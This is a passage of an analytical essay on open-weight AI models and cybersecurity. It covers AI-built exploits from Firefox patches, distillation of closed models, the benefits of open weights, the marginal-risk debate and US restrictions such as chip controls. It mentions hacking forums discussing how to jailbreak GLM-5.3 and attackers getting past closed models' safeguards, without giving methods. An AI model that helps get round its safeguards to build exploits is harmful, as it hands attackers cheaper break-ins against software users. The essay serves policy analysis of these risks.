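In June, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reported that Mythos Preview, a closed model, had already built 8 attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. Those attacks ran the attacker's code, which is more serious than reading files, so Epoch's test doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had fully caught up. The test does show that many criminals could now afford to exploit a patch gap that was tolerable when attacks took rare expertise. Developers can respond without any control over the model by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering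 it.

The next stage is a small local model with the same ability. General ability seems to reach small models about ten months after the frontier. If hacking skill did the same, defenders would have roughly three to six months between the large open-weight model and the small one. This is a guess, because hacking skill can spread faster or slower than general ability.

An attacker can rent hardware for a larger model instead of waiting for a small one that fits on an ordinary computer. The four GPUs in the Pegatron study could hold GLM-5.3 and would rent for $16 an hour at that study's prices. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash needs hardware somewhere between a laptop and a rented server. A programmer's blog post, jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, argues that anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3-Flash day and night, so attackers can repeat attacks in a loop. When a model fits on an ordinary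 computer, the main change is that no cloud company has a customer record or a server to shut down.

### How much distillation explains

Open-weight developers can shorten their lag behind closed models through distillation, which doesn't require access to the closed models' weights. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. For programming tasks, the developer can also run the code and discard answers that fail. The new model then learns from finished solutions instead of discovering them by trial and error.

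A million 3,000-token answers would cost only $60,000 at Opus 5.5's output price of $20 per million tokens. The developer still has to choose useful prompts and pay to train its own model.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation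 in July as a standard technique.

Public test results give some evidence of how much distillation contributes, but not enough to determine it. A model trained mostly on another model's answers should be weakest where that other model refuses to answer. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, with near-parity on command-line work and no success at the hardest level of exploit development. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. But exploits are also harder than most command-line jobs, so a model trained without distillation could show the same gap.

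GLM-5.3 suggests that a model can gain hacking skills without imitating another model. Z.ai says it improved the model's skills through practice, which doesn't require another model's answers because software can check whether an attack worked. GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5 on CyberGym would be hard to get from imitation alone, although safeguards could have lowered Fable 5's score. Imitation and practice probably both matter, perhaps in different proportions for different skills.

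How long defenders will have to prepare depends partly on how much distillation helps open-weight models catch up with frontier models. If distillation explains most of the catching up, American providers can lengthen the lag by finding and blocking the accounts that collect their models' answers for training. If it is a minor factor, blocking accounts will have little effect on the lag and will inconvenience some legitimate customers.

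### What open weights offer in return

Many of the benefits of local models come from the same lack of outside control, which keeps users' files private and protects them from losing access. The June suspension showed that a provider can't guarantee access even when it wants to.

Open weights also let people build things that no company would sell them. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness in AI, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that is making speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. Neither project needs a frontier model, so a rule that covers only the most capable systems could leave both unaffected.

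Any company can host an open-weight model, and this competition limits how much the model's developer can charge, even for people who never download anything. According to AISI, tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time cost $15.17 each with Opus and an estimated $6.12 with GLM at the developers' advertised prices.

Researchers need weights to study how a model works inside. AISI, which warns about the risks of open release, uses open-weight models for some of its safety research. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that used these models to find weaknesses in safeguards and develop safer training methods. Providers could give selected researchers similar access to closed models, but the providers would then choose who can look for their mistakes.

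Security teams benefit as well. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. The networking company Cisco has released open-weight models that look for flaws in code. Z.ai defends GLM-5.3 by saying that small security teams and open-source developers shouldn't have to depend on a few closed companies for advanced tools.

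This argument is strongest for defenders who can't get the best closed models. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may gain a lot from an open-weight model several months behind Mythos 5, but will need time to act on what the model finds. The same model adds little for a large bank that already has access to Mythos 5. Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated and says the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly.

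### The marginal-risk argument

Supporters of open release say that critics should compare a new model with what attackers already have:

marginal risk = expected harm with the weights public − expected harm without them

Attackers would do some harm even without a new model release, because they already have older open-weight models, ordinary hacking tools, skilled people and closed models whose safeguards they sometimes get past. If they would break into 100 companies a year anyway and a new release raises this to 110, the release is responsible for 10 break-ins, even if the attackers used the new model in all 110.

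When each model is compared only with the previous one, each release can look harmless while total harm grows. If eight releases in a row each raised the number of break-ins by 10%, the number would more than double (1.1^8 = 2.14), but a regulator using this comparison would never find a reason to object. Comparing each model with a world in which no developer had released such models would show the full increase, but nobody can observe that world.

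Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, made the best-known version of the argument in autumn 2026. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible harm, and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. A wave of reports of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software.

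Lambert has a fair point that some predictions were exaggerated. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". By late October, Lambert could cite serious problems for technology companies but no collapse of public infrastructure. He also notes that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the page that contains it.

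But the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence of what would have followed a release in April. By September, defenders had had months to use Mythos Preview, and Firefox alone had received hundreds of fixes. An April release would have given attackers the model before most of that work. GLM-5.3 may also have been less capable than Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote on 23 October that it scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be models from late March to late April. If Epoch counted back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights instead, those models came out before Mythos Preview.

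A month is also a short time to judge by, because criminals have to learn a new tool and victims may not discover a break-in until long afterwards. In June, a security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions show interest in the model but don't show that any attacks have succeeded.

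Investigators may never learn which attacks involved an open-weight model, because no outside provider receives the logs from a private copy. They also can't infer this from the wave of reported flaws, since defenders use the same models to find and report flaws. Lambert reads the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working, but it could equally mean that flaws are appearing faster than people can fix them. The number of reports alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

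The evidence so far suggests that releasing open-weight models does not cause immediate catastrophe, but is not harmless either. These models have made some serious attacks cheaper, though the extra harm has not been measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder test of Lambert's view than GLM-5.3, but its weights have been public only since 4 November.

### What the United States can still restrict

The national-security case focuses on China. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. According to Mozilla, US policymakers debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

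A ban on American companies publishing weights would not cover most of the models people use. Eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. A ban on Americans using Chinese models would deprive law-abiding companies of a cheaper substitute, while criminals would keep their copies. Neither ban would delete the copies that people around the world have already downloaded.

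The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risks, but it reportedly doesn't cover open models. Review before release matters most for open models, since a provider can still correct a closed model afterwards.

Developers can also delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested its protections and gave selected security partners early access. Two weeks is better than no delay, but Mozilla spent at least a month fixing Firefox with a model of this kind, and most organisations are slower. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights only after the API launch, which gave outsiders a short time to test the model while Moonshot could still withhold the weights.

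Chip controls affect only future models. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used such data centres abroad to access Nvidia chips they couldn't import. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

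On Raschka's chart, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out. If no stronger open-weight model appeared for a year, the lag would grow to about 14 months. Other developers would probably release a stronger one sooner, so the real lag should be shorter. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match, during 2027, the hacking ability of the best closed models of December 2026.
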